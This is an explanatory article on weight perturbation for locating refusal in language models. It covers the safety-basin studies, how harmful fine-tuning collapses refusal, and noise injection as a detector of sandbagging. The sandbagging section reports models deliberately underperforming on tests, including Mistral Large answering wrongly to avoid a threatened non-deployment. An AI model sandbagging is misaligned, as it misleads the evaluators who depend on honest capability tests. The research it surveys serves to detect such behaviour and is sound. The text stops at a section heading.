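# Weight perturbation as a way to locate refusal and other trained behaviors in language models

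## Locating a trained behavior inside a language model

Weight perturbation is a method for studying a neural network by changing some of its parameters and measuring how its behavior changes. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and even a fairly small language model has several billion of them. A researcher may add random noise to some weights, set them to zero, or replace them with values from another model. If changing one part of the network breaks one behavior and leaves the others intact, the model may store that behavior in that part.

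Much of this work concerns refusal, the trained tendency of a chat model to decline harmful requests. Developers add most of it late in training, so an earlier version of the same model usually exists for comparison. Its location also matters in practice because further training, compression and merging with another model all change weights and could damage refusal by accident. The wider field is called mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define in *Unboxing the Black Box* as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Localization, one task within this field, means finding which parts of a network a behavior depends on.

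### How a transformer adds up its layers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the tokens through a stack of layers with the same structure. The model first looks up a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write one layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

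x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer does this with many attention heads. A head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, reads from the residual stream at the relevant positions, and writes a transformed version of that information into the stream at the current position.

The MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. One weight matrix turns the stream vector into a longer list of hidden values, a nonlinear function suppresses some of these and passes others, and a second matrix turns the list back into a vector that the layer adds to the stream. Each hidden value belongs to one neuron. A neuron's incoming weights determine which patterns activate it, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the stream. Many recent models also have a gating matrix, whose output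 multiplies the hidden values.

The activations of a head or neuron are the values it computes on a particular prompt. They vary with the prompt, while the weights, which were set during training, stay the same.

Every component only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the starting vector plus one term for each head and neuron. This makes localization feasible because a researcher can remove one term and see what the model does without it. But later components read the running sum, so removing an early term also changes the terms they add.

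### How refusal gets into the weights

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The product of this pretraining is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the first common step, the model sees prompts together with good answers, and training raises the probability of each answer token. To teach refusal, developers mix in harmful prompts whose "good answer" is a polite refusal. It does not take many: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) — a paper on over-refusal — 

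puts the share at about 5% of the examples, which is often enough for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. The training loss, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* writes it out, treats refusals and ordinary answers identically, as text to imitate. Another common step, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is the refusal.

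Post-training does not change the architecture, so each weight w in the trained model has a counterpart w₀ in the base model. The differences w − w₀ contain everything that post-training did, including the changes behind refusal as well as those behind instruction following, formatting and tone.

Base models already refuse some harmful queries. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful queries to three models that had only been pretrained. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. Developers can also deliberately train refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a pretraining dataset made by turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. A comparison with the base model therefore shows what post-training added, which may be only part of the model's tendency to refuse.

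Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision, and a form of preference optimization, on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The training method, not only the data, changed how the models computed refusal. Findings about where one model computes refusal may therefore be of little use for a model with a different training history.

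Results also depend on the prompts, including their language. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests in English, but gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated versions. Results from an experiment that uses only English prompts may therefore not apply to refusal in other languages.

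### What "where" could mean

Saying that a model stores refusal in a particular layer can mean that someone can tell from that layer's activations alone whether a request is harmful or whether the model will decline it. It can also mean that changing those activations changes the model's answer, or that post-training produced the refusal behavior by changing that layer's weights.

The layers where a signal can be read, the components a behavior depends on, and the weights that training changed can be in different parts of the same network. Suppose that post-training changes only a few early neurons, so that they write a strong "harmful request" signal into the residual stream, and that a head in the middle of the network, unchanged since pretraining, carries this signal to the last token, where the answer begins. The signal is then readable in many layers, and switching off the head breaks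 refusal, even though the changed weights all belong to the early neurons. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, warn that a module may look decisive because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream, even though its own parameters do not implement the capability. In their experiments on instruction following, interventions on activations pointed mainly to heads in the middle layers, while interventions on weights pointed to neurons in shallow ones.

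Post-training also affects some representations more than others. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped where activations carried factual knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training. The two maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. But the direction in activation space that they associated with refusal differed between the base and post-trained models. So refusal is a better candidate than factual knowledge for a search among the weights that post-training changed.

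Correctly identifying where a behavior takes effect may be a poor guide to which weights to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. For each fact, they corrupted the input, restored the original activations in a few layers at a time, and measured how far this recovered the right answer. Then they edited the weights of single layers to overwrite the fact. If the activations showed where to edit, edits should have succeeded more where restoring activations recovered more of the answer. At layer 6, the usual choice for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the activation results raised this to only 94.8%. The experiment tested facts, not refusal, and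 writing in a new answer is a different task from finding the old one. Still, it shows that causal results from activations cannot be assumed to identify which weights to change.

A behavior may also have no single location. Yu and colleagues repeatedly searched the same model for a small set of neurons that could produce refusal by itself. The searches returned different sets, each sufficient for refusal, so none was the behavior's only location. The average overlap between two sets was 0.26, measured as the number of neurons they shared divided by the number in at least one of them.

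### Ablation, patching and probing

Most of what researchers know about refusal inside language models comes from methods that read or change activations, so weight perturbation needs to be judged against those methods.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many prompts. It tests whether the model needs the component for the behavior. It requires one forward pass (one run of the model) for each component and prompt. For a single head or neuron, setting the output to zero has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so this ablation can be done on either activations or weights. However, a component may never output zero in normal use, so some of the damage can come from giving later layers an input they do not normally receive.

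Activation patching uses two prompts, for example a harmful request that the model refuses and a similar harmless one that it answers. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the second, and measures how much the output changes. This tests whether the component carries the difference between the two prompts. Patching is more specific than ablation because the replacement is a value the component takes on a real prompt, but patching every component takes a great deal of compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Each would need its own forward pass, and a reliable result needs many pairs of prompts.

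Attribution patching estimates all those effects at once. For each component it multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation changes:

estimated effect = (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) · gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effect that activation patching would have for every component, using two forward passes and one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients) per pair of prompts. The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly with a component's activation, so it can miss important components when the relationship is nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues therefore use it to shortlist components, then check the top candidates with activation patching.

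Probing trains a simple classifier, often a linear one, on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a request is harmful. It tests whether that information is readable at a given point in the network. It requires labeled examples, one forward pass for each, and little enough training that it can be repeated at every layer. But probing changes nothing in the model, and Zhang and colleagues stress that high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. They rate the method's causal strength as weak.

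### What a weight perturbation measures

Activation patching is applied to one prompt, usually at one token position, whereas a weight change applies to every prompt and position. Changing weights is therefore less targeted, but it is closer to what training did, since training also changed the weights.

To measure the effect, take a refusal loss L: the negative log-probability that the model gives to a refusal, averaged over a set of harmful prompts. The loss is low when the model refuses readily. Now add a change d to the weights, where d is a list with one entry per weight. If the change is small, a Taylor expansion gives

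change in L ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss along each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how those slopes change. Its diagonal entries give the curvature along each single weight, and the other entries describe how pairs of weights interact.

The expansion has long been used in pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller. In 1989, *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, used it to choose which weights to delete from a digit-recognition network. The network had about 2,600 parameters and its Hessian had 6.5 million entries, so they kept only the diagonal, which leaves out interactions between parameters. The predicted damage agreed well with the real damage until they had deleted about 30% of the parameters. Beyond that point, the interactions and higher-order terms they had ignored became too large.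 The formula is a local approximation, so it can fail for large perturbations.

Setting a weight to zero means d = −w. For a single weight with slope g and curvature h, the estimated change in loss is −gw + ½hw². Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first term because a network at the end of training sits near a minimum of its loss, where the slope is close to zero. *Sensitivity-LoRA* (2025) makes the same argument for language models and uses the diagonal of the Hessian to measure weight sensitivity. Dropping the slope term is reasonable for the loss that training minimized, but much less safe for a refusal loss, because refusals were a small part of the training mixture and the slope for refusal alone need not be close to zero. The SNIP score, which some studies of refusal use, instead keeps only the product of weight and gradient.

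With random noise, each entry of d is an independent draw with mean zero and standard deviation s. Positive and negative draws cancel in the slope term, so its average is zero. The interaction terms average out in the same way. What remains is the curvature of each weight multiplied by the average of its squared draw, which is s², so that

average change in L ≈ ½ s² × trace(H)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, checked this on fine-tuned networks by averaging over 100 draws of noise, and the error of the approximation was under 3%. A single draw can mislead badly, though, because the slope term vanishes only on average. Their remedy is to test each draw with both signs, d and −d, which cancels the slope term exactly.

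The trace is also much easier to work with than the full Hessian. One 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix has nearly 17 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses the trace to summarize a layer's sensitivity in one number. For a refusal loss, some of the curvatures that the trace sums can be negative away from a minimum, and noise in a layer could then make refusals slightly more likely on average.

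The results also depend on how the noise is scaled. A researcher can add noise of the same size to every weight or scale the noise in proportion to each weight. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) measured how much of each kind of noise models in the Pythia family could tolerate before their loss rose by a set amount. With proportional noise, tolerance mostly fell as the models became more complex by the paper's measure. The trend was less clear with fixed-size noise, probably because the weights had changed in size during training.

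Setting the perturbation to d = w₀ − w restores a weight w to w₀, its value before post-training, and leaves the other weights unchanged. If post-training never changed a weight, d = 0 and the measured effect is exactly zero, however much refusal depends on that weight. Weight patching makes the same comparison in the opposite direction by copying trained weights into the base model to see how much of the behavior appears.

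### Two weights, three perturbations

These measures can diverge widely, as an invented example with two weights shows. Weight A is large (w = 1.5), lies in a flat part of the refusal loss (slope g = −0.2, curvature 0.1), and moved little in post-training (from a base value of 1.4). Weight B is small (w = 0.2), lies in a sharply curved part (g = −0.5, curvature 4), and changed sign in post-training (from a base value of −0.2).

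Zeroing A means d = −1.5. The slope term is (−0.2)(−1.5) = 0.30 and the curvature term is ½ × 0.1 × 1.5² ≈ 0.11, for a total of 0.41. Restoring B means d = −0.4, so the slope term is 0.20 and the curvature term is ½ × 4 × 0.4² = 0.32, for a total of 0.52. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Perturbation | Rise in refusal loss, A | Rise in refusal loss, B | More sensitive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
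| Set to zero | 0.41 | 0.18 | A |
| Noise, s = 0.1 (average) | 0.0005 | 0.02 | B |
| Restore base value | 0.02 | 0.52 | B |

Because the loss is a negative log-probability, a rise of 0.41 cuts the probability of a typical refusal by about a third, and a rise of 0.52 cuts it by about 40%. Zeroing the weights would rank A as more important, while adding noise would rank B higher by a factor of 40, and restoring base values would rank B higher by a factor of about 25. All three results would be correct. Zeroing changes A more because A is larger, the effect of fixed-size noise depends only on curvature, and the effect of restoration depends heavily on how far post-training moved the weight. The ranking also depends on how the noise is scaled. If its standard deviation is 10% of each weight instead of a flat 0.1, the average loss increases are 0.0011 for A and 0.0008 for B, which puts A first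 again. A claim that a weight or layer is "sensitive" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the perturbation.

The example also shows that estimates based only on the gradient can be inaccurate. Using only the slope term to estimate how much worse restoring B makes the result gives 0.20, well under half the true figure of 0.52. Starting from the base value, where the slope is −2.1, the same method overestimates the improvement from moving to the trained value, giving 0.84.

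The increases in loss from zeroing individual weights do not simply add up. Zeroing A and B separately raises the loss by a total of 0.59. If their interaction term in the Hessian is 0.5, zeroing both together raises it by 0.74, and if the term is −0.5, by 0.44. One would expect a positive interaction when each weight can compensate for the other's removal, so testing one weight at a time will underestimate the importance of such pairs.

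Perturbing a weight can greatly raise refusal loss even if the weight is not specific to refusal. Perturbing a weight that the model needs to write grammatical English will also raise refusal loss, since refusals are written in English. To find weights that matter for refusal in particular, a researcher has to check how the same perturbation, at the same strength, affects a second measure, such as the loss on ordinary text or accuracy on harmless questions, and look for weights where it damages refusal more.

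## Random noise in all the weights

The least targeted weight perturbation adds random noise to every parameter of a model at once. It can show which behaviors fail at low noise levels and which persist at higher ones, but it cannot locate a behavior in a particular layer or neuron. Researchers have added noise to chat models to see how much it takes to disrupt refusal, and to models that underperform on purpose to test whether it restores the hidden ability.

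### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured refusal along straight lines through the space of possible weights. They drew a random direction d, with one Gaussian number per weight, and rescaled it in each layer i to match the size of that layer's own weights θᵢ:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

The bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The researchers then tested models with weights θ + αd̂ for a range of α. At α = 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise in each layer is a tenth of the layer's typical (root-mean-square) weight. The rescaling matters because a network can often compute the same function with larger weights in one layer and smaller ones in the next. Noise of a fixed size would damage two equivalent networks by different amounts.

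The sweep covered α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps. At each step, each model answered the first 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of 520, and a program searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. An answer without one counted as a successful attack. The four models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5.

In all four models, the attack success rate stayed at its original low level near α = 0, then jumped almost like a step beyond a certain distance. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the "safety basin". Its width and depth differed between models, and Llama-2-13B-chat had a wider basin than the 7B version. Llama-2-7B-chat's capability scores, measured on three subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, changed gradually instead, and its foreign policy score was slightly higher at α = 0.15 than at zero. Peng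 and colleagues concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety.

They condensed each curve into a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate), over α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, counting only points where the rate is below 100

The published scores are averages over three random directions, which came close to the average over eight. Llama-3 scored 90.4 (with Llama-2's system prompt, since it had none of its own), Llama-2 85.3 and Mistral 82.0. Vicuna's score is 77.4 in one table and 73.3 in another. Without noise, the four models looked almost equally safe, with attack success rates between 0.2% and 2.5% on the full set of 520 requests.

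Taken literally, the condition at the end of the formula drops every point at which all attacks succeed, so the score can miss how wide a range of α a model stays safe over. A model that refuses every attack out to |α| = 0.4 and none beyond would score 100, and so would a model that refuses every attack only out to 0.1. Without the condition, they would score 80 and 20. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to later work. Real curves are not perfect steps, so width probably affects the published scores to some extent.

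The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Across five system prompts, an older version of Mistral-7B scored from 20.8 to 86.2 with the same weights.

### How much of the cliff comes from the scoring

Keyword scoring can err in both directions. At α = ±0.5, Llama-2 produced gibberish, which counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. The outer edge of the curve therefore shows a model that has stopped working. Keyword scoring also credited the base version of Llama-2 with refusals because the model repeated safety language from the system prompt.

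Still, gibberish does not explain the whole drop in refusals. Llama-2's refusals failed before |α| reached about 0.4, and its text on 80 ordinary prompts stayed fluent up to that point. Peng and colleagues found a similarly shaped basin when they replaced the keywords with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and again when they used a second set of harmful requests.

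In their sample outputs, the perturbed Llama-2 at α = −0.25 solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly and began to comply with a harmful request. At α = +0.25, which reverses the sign of the same noise, it refused the request but failed the arithmetic, responding that the question was unclear. These are single examples, but they show why a few draws of noise cannot establish which of two behaviors is more fragile. The slope term in the expansion of the loss changes sign with the noise, and at this strength it evidently had not averaged out.

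Abilities unrelated to safety can also drop sharply as noise increases. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to math, coding and general knowledge, using noise of the same size for every weight. They found a basin for each ability, a range of noise over which performance stays fairly stable. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal on AdvBench stayed at 100% up to a noise standard deviation of 0.001. Math stayed at 84% and general knowledge at 76% up to 0.0015. Coding fell from 88% to 74% at 0.004 and to zero by 0.006.

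Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how each study scored capability. They say Peng and colleagues used the likelihood that the model assigns to the right answer, which changes smoothly. Chen and colleagues instead marked each generated answer right or wrong. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood, its curve became smooth too.

Yes-or-no scoring can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a model always produces its most probable answer, and noise gradually lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.99 to 0.55. The model still refuses every time, but at 0.45 it stops refusing. If most of the 80 requests cross 0.5 at about the same noise level, the plot stays flat and then changes sharply, even though the probabilities changed gradually. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the basins, because inside them the wording of the answers often changed while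 the final answer stayed correct. Their argument is reasonable for math and coding, but for refusal, much of the contrast between sudden collapse and gradual decline may come from comparing two kinds of score.

When all behaviors are measured with the same kind of score, refusal is not always the first to fail. In the Llama and Qwen models that Chen and colleagues tested, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, and coding was more fragile than either. In their Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower. In the Qwen models, the safety basin also widened with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B hardly had one, and the 32B model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's.

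### Random directions and the directions training takes

A wide basin doesn't show that refusal is hard to dislodge, because random noise barely tests the directions in which training moves a model. In a space with n dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is about √(2/(πn)), where 0 means perpendicular. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 0.00001. A random direction would therefore have missed the path of fine-tuning almost entirely, so Peng and colleagues plotted fine-tuning on their landscape along the line from the starting weights to the final ones. Along that line, fine-tuning on harmful examples moved Llama-2 out of the basin.

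Noise with standard deviation σ moves a model with n weights a distance of about σ√n, so for Qwen2.5-7B a σ of 0.003 amounts to a distance of about 251. Chen and colleagues found that under that much noise the model still gave safe answers at least 90% of the time, on average. The distance between the model's base and post-trained versions was only 26, about a tenth as far, yet undoing post-training returns the base model, which refuses far less often. A brief run of fine-tuning on harmful data moved the weights by 0.07. When the weights were moved in the direction of such fine-tuning, refusal collapsed early, while math, coding and general knowledge held up.

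The direction toward an official long-context version of the same Qwen model looked much like a random direction. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave a narrower basin. When Chen and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the worst direction, the model lost every ability they measured at the smallest step plotted. They also followed the gradient from coding examples with hidden security flaws. Earlier work had shown that training on these examples makes models misbehave on unrelated questions. The safety basin was much narrower along this gradient than along the gradient from secure code, but general knowledge was about equally robust in both directions.

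In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quantified the asymmetry by measuring how far they could perturb the weights in each of two directions while keeping the model acceptably safe. The alignment direction was the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned base, and the harmful direction was the weight change produced by fine-tuning on harmful data.

| Model | Tolerance, alignment direction | Tolerance, harmful direction | Ratio |
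|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Even the wide direction must have a limit, since going backward far enough leads to the base model. The same study's practical test is more persuasive than the geometry. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks with some harmful examples mixed in, and the models gave harmful answers 35.5% of the time on average. When they penalized weight changes that departed from the alignment direction, the average was 6.9%. Penalizing changes along that direction instead left the harmful scores high.

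The evidence is weaker for the paper's further claim that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction. The cosine with that direction was 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. Both are practically zero, as expected for almost any two directions in such a large space.

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical link between random noise and training in any direction. Suppose a developer adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to the weights before each use and looks at the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving the underlying weights by a distance D can then change this average by at most

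D / (σ√(2π))

With σ = 0.003, the bound reaches 1 at a distance of about 0.0075, and beyond that it allows the score to fall to zero. The shortest fine-tuning run they measured covered nearly ten times that distance, so the theorem, though correct, currently gives no guarantee about real fine-tuning.

One experiment does suggest that models more resistant to random weight noise forget less when fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues trained a model of 127 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, while adding noise to its weights, and compared it with one trained normally. When they later fine-tuned both on Alpaca, the loss on the original text rose from 2.97 to 3.37 for the noise-trained model and from 2.94 to 3.49 for the other. But the experiment measured ordinary language modeling in a very small network. Showing that the same holds for safety training would take a similar test on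 refusal in a large one.

### VISAGE as a yardstick

Peng and colleagues proposed VISAGE to predict how well a model's safety would survive fine-tuning, but they tested the prediction on only two models. After fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples, Llama-2, which had the higher VISAGE score, complied with 90% of the 80 requests, and Vicuna complied with 95%. After fine-tuning on a larger set, both complied with all of them. The first result matches the predicted order, but the difference is small, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

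Later studies have mostly used the score to compare versions of the same model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset. The model scored 21.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, and 28.8, 32.1 and 56.1 with three methods meant to preserve or restore safety. The last two methods had looked nearly equal in a normal test, where the model gave harmful answers to 3.4% and 1.5% of requests. If the VISAGE gap is real, the score reveals a difference in robustness that the normal test almost missed, which is the best argument for having such a score.

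In a follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) averaged over 100 random directions, a considerable improvement on three. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 Dolly examples, chosen at random or by the size of each example's gradient.

| Model | Version | VISAGE | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before fine-tuning | 78.5 | 2.1% |
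| | Examples near the median gradient | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| | Random examples | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| | Examples with the largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before fine-tuning | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| | Examples near the median gradient | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| | Random examples | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| | Examples with the largest gradients | 48.9 | 15.1% |

The two measures rank the versions of each model identically, but VISAGE changes earlier. The mildest fine-tuning lowered Qwen's VISAGE score by 13 points while raising its attack success rate by less than 4, so VISAGE could be useful as an early warning. Scores from different papers are not on a common scale because the 2026 study set the range of α separately for each model, while the 2025 study used −0.5 to 0.5 throughout.

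### Noise that improves test scores

If noise can break refusal while a model still writes fluently, it may also break other behaviors that keep a model from using an ability. One such behavior is sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's real ability on a test. Sandbagging matters because developers and governments rely on tests to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that random noise should almost never make an honest model perform much better, so a large improvement would suggest that the model had been sandbagging.

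They added Gaussian noise to the weights with standard deviations from 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001, and repeated the sweep with five random seeds. Above 0.01 the models became incoherent. For each model and test, they computed an improvement ratio, which is the best score any noisy version reached divided by the score without noise.

Tice and colleagues produced the underperformance in three ways. They instructed some models to answer badly. Others were password-locked, which means they had been fine-tuned to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. These were compared with the same model given the password. In the third case, the system prompt asked Mistral Large for its best effort, but while looking for the test questions the model found a developer's note saying that a model scoring above 5% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of the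 subject. In the control version, the threat applied to models that did poorly.

| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio, normal | Ratio, underperforming | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Instruction | 1.06 | 1.45 | 25% |
| Phi-3-medium, AI2 science questions | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 | about 25% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 | near 0 |
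| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 | near 0 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 | near 0 |

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems that require a written numerical answer. For the password-locked models and Mistral Large, small add-on matrices applied the noise to the linear layers only, at a scale chosen to match noise added directly to the weights.

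In every combination of instructed model and test that was run repeatedly, the underperforming version improved significantly more than the normal one. A simple classifier given only the ratio identified sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Two noisy versions of Mistral Large scored 100% on 30 problems, up from 66.6% without noise. Without noise, the model's written reasoning often cited the threat in the note as a reason for a wrong answer, while the two versions with perfect scores never mentioned the note. The underperformance was fairly fragile, though, since removing one phrase about monitoring from the system prompt restored full performance without noise.

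### Are the gains more than a drift toward chance?

A model that tries to fail a four-option multiple-choice test can score well below the 25% expected from guessing. Any disruption that scrambles its answers will raise that score toward 25%, even if it restores no knowledge. The improvement ratio therefore cannot be used to distinguish restored knowledge from scrambled answers.

The largest ratio in the table, 10.29, is for Phi-3-medium, which was instructed to get the vast majority of questions wrong. Its starting score was at most 9.7%, because the noisy score cannot exceed 100%. But the ratio alone does not rule out a starting score of 2.4%, in which case the tenfold gain would only have raised the score to chance.

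Llama-3-8B on MMLU is a less extreme case. It was told to get about three quarters of the answers wrong, the result expected from random guessing. If it hit that target, a ratio of 1.45 corresponds to a score of 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. But m is the best of 500 noisy results, from 100 noise levels with five seeds each. If 500 models guessed at random on a 100-question test, the best would score about 38%. The comparison with normal models does not fully correct for this, because luck raises a low score by a larger proportion than a high one. The MMLU ratio alone is therefore weak evidence of recovered knowledge.

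Other results from Tice and colleagues show that noise does more than move scores toward chance. They told Llama-3-8B to answer at most x% of the science questions correctly, for ten values of x, and the model adjusted its score accordingly. Noise improved the score by more than 10% for every x below 70. At 70, the limit is already close to the model's real ability of about 75%. If noise only randomized the answers, a model that started at 50% would get worse, so the gains must come from knowledge the model was withholding.

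GSM8K avoids the problem because a random number is almost never the right answer. The improvement ratios there were 1.80 for Llama-3-8B, 1.86 for an instructed Mistral-7B (with a large standard error of 0.57) and 5.00 for the password-locked DeepSeek model. Mistral Large's perfect score is also hard to attribute to luck. If noise had left it with an independent two-in-three chance on each problem, it would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts.

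The noise may restore something fairly simple, however. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small independent reproduction, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 350 GSM8K problems with ten seeds and five noise levels. Only some seeds brought the score back up, and in some cases a little noise lowered the score while more of the same noise raised it. The model mostly underperformed by skipping its step-by-step working and guessing a number, and its accuracy closely tracked how often it skipped the working. Restoring the habit of working through a problem would be enough to explain most of the recovery. The model still had the ability in either case, but the noise may have removed a behavior as basic as following the instruction to do badly.

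The method also works only if noise disrupts the underperformance before it damages the ability. Tice and colleagues caution that harder tasks, such as software engineering, may rely on more fragile abilities. A model that sandbagged on such a task might show no improvement at any noise level, so a lack of improvement is poor evidence that a model is doing its best.

### Fragility without location

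These experiments compare how easily noise disrupts different behaviors. If a noisy model still solves math problems but no longer underperforms on purpose, or still writes fluently but no longer refuses, the behavior it lost was more fragile under that noise. Llama-3-8B's largest gain on MMLU in the initial sweep came with noise at a standard deviation of 0.0012, about the level at which Qwen2.5-7B's math and general knowledge were still unaffected. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that noise can stop a model from following an instruction to fail while leaving its knowledge nearly intact.

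It is tempting to go one step further and conclude that the fragile behavior occupies few weights, or a particular set of layers. The mathematics does not allow this. If the noise has standard deviation s_l in layer l, the trace formula for the average rise in refusal loss splits into one term per layer:

½ × (s₁² × trace(H₁) + s₂² × trace(H₂) + … )

where H_l is the part of the Hessian that belongs to layer l. An experiment that adds noise everywhere measures only the total. A model whose refusal loss is sharply curved in one layer and flat in all the others can give the same total as a model whose curvature is spread evenly across 30 layers. Averaging over more random directions makes the total more precise, but it does not separate the terms.

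The sandbagging results also don't show where in the network the behavior is located. The test score would rise whether the noise disturbed the weights that process the instruction, those that turn a known answer into a wrong one, or those that determine whether the model writes out its working. Distinguishing these cases requires adding noise to one part of the network at a time.

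## Noise confined to one layer or attention head

When a researcher adds noise to only one layer, the formula for the average rise in refusal loss has a single term instead of a sum over all layers. Repeating the test for every layer gives a sensitivity map, which ranks the layers by how much perturbing each one changes a behavior.

### The loop over layers

A program adds noise to one layer, measures the behavior, restores the original weights and moves on to the next layer. The same procedure works for attention heads or groups of neurons.

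Many studies scale the noise to each weight, replacing w with w(1 + ε), where ε is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is small, the average rise in loss from noise in one layer is

½ σ² × (w₁²h₁ + w₂²h₂ + … )

where h is the curvature along each weight in that layer. Le Cun and colleagues used ½hw² to estimate the damage from deleting one weight, so weak proportional noise should rank layers in the same order as the sum of those estimates. Noise of a fixed size drops the w² factors and ranks layers with small weights higher.

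A single draw of noise can mislead here too, so researchers repeat the loop with several random seeds. The spread of results across seeds shows whether a difference between two layers is larger than chance would produce.

However, using more seeds does not separate a specific effect from general damage. Suppose noise in layer 2 raises refusal loss by 0.8 and loss on ordinary text by 0.4, while the same noise in layer 14 raises refusal loss by 0.5 and loss on ordinary text by 0.05. Refusal is more sensitive to noise in layer 2, but the effect of noise in layer 14 is more specific to refusal. A fair comparison would require adjusting the noise in each layer until loss on ordinary text rises by the same amount, and then comparing refusals.

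Another control is to perturb the same number of randomly chosen components. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) used this control in a study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Perturbing components linked to a particular type of aphasia produced more systematic, aphasia-like errors than perturbing random ones.

### Picture naming in a damaged model

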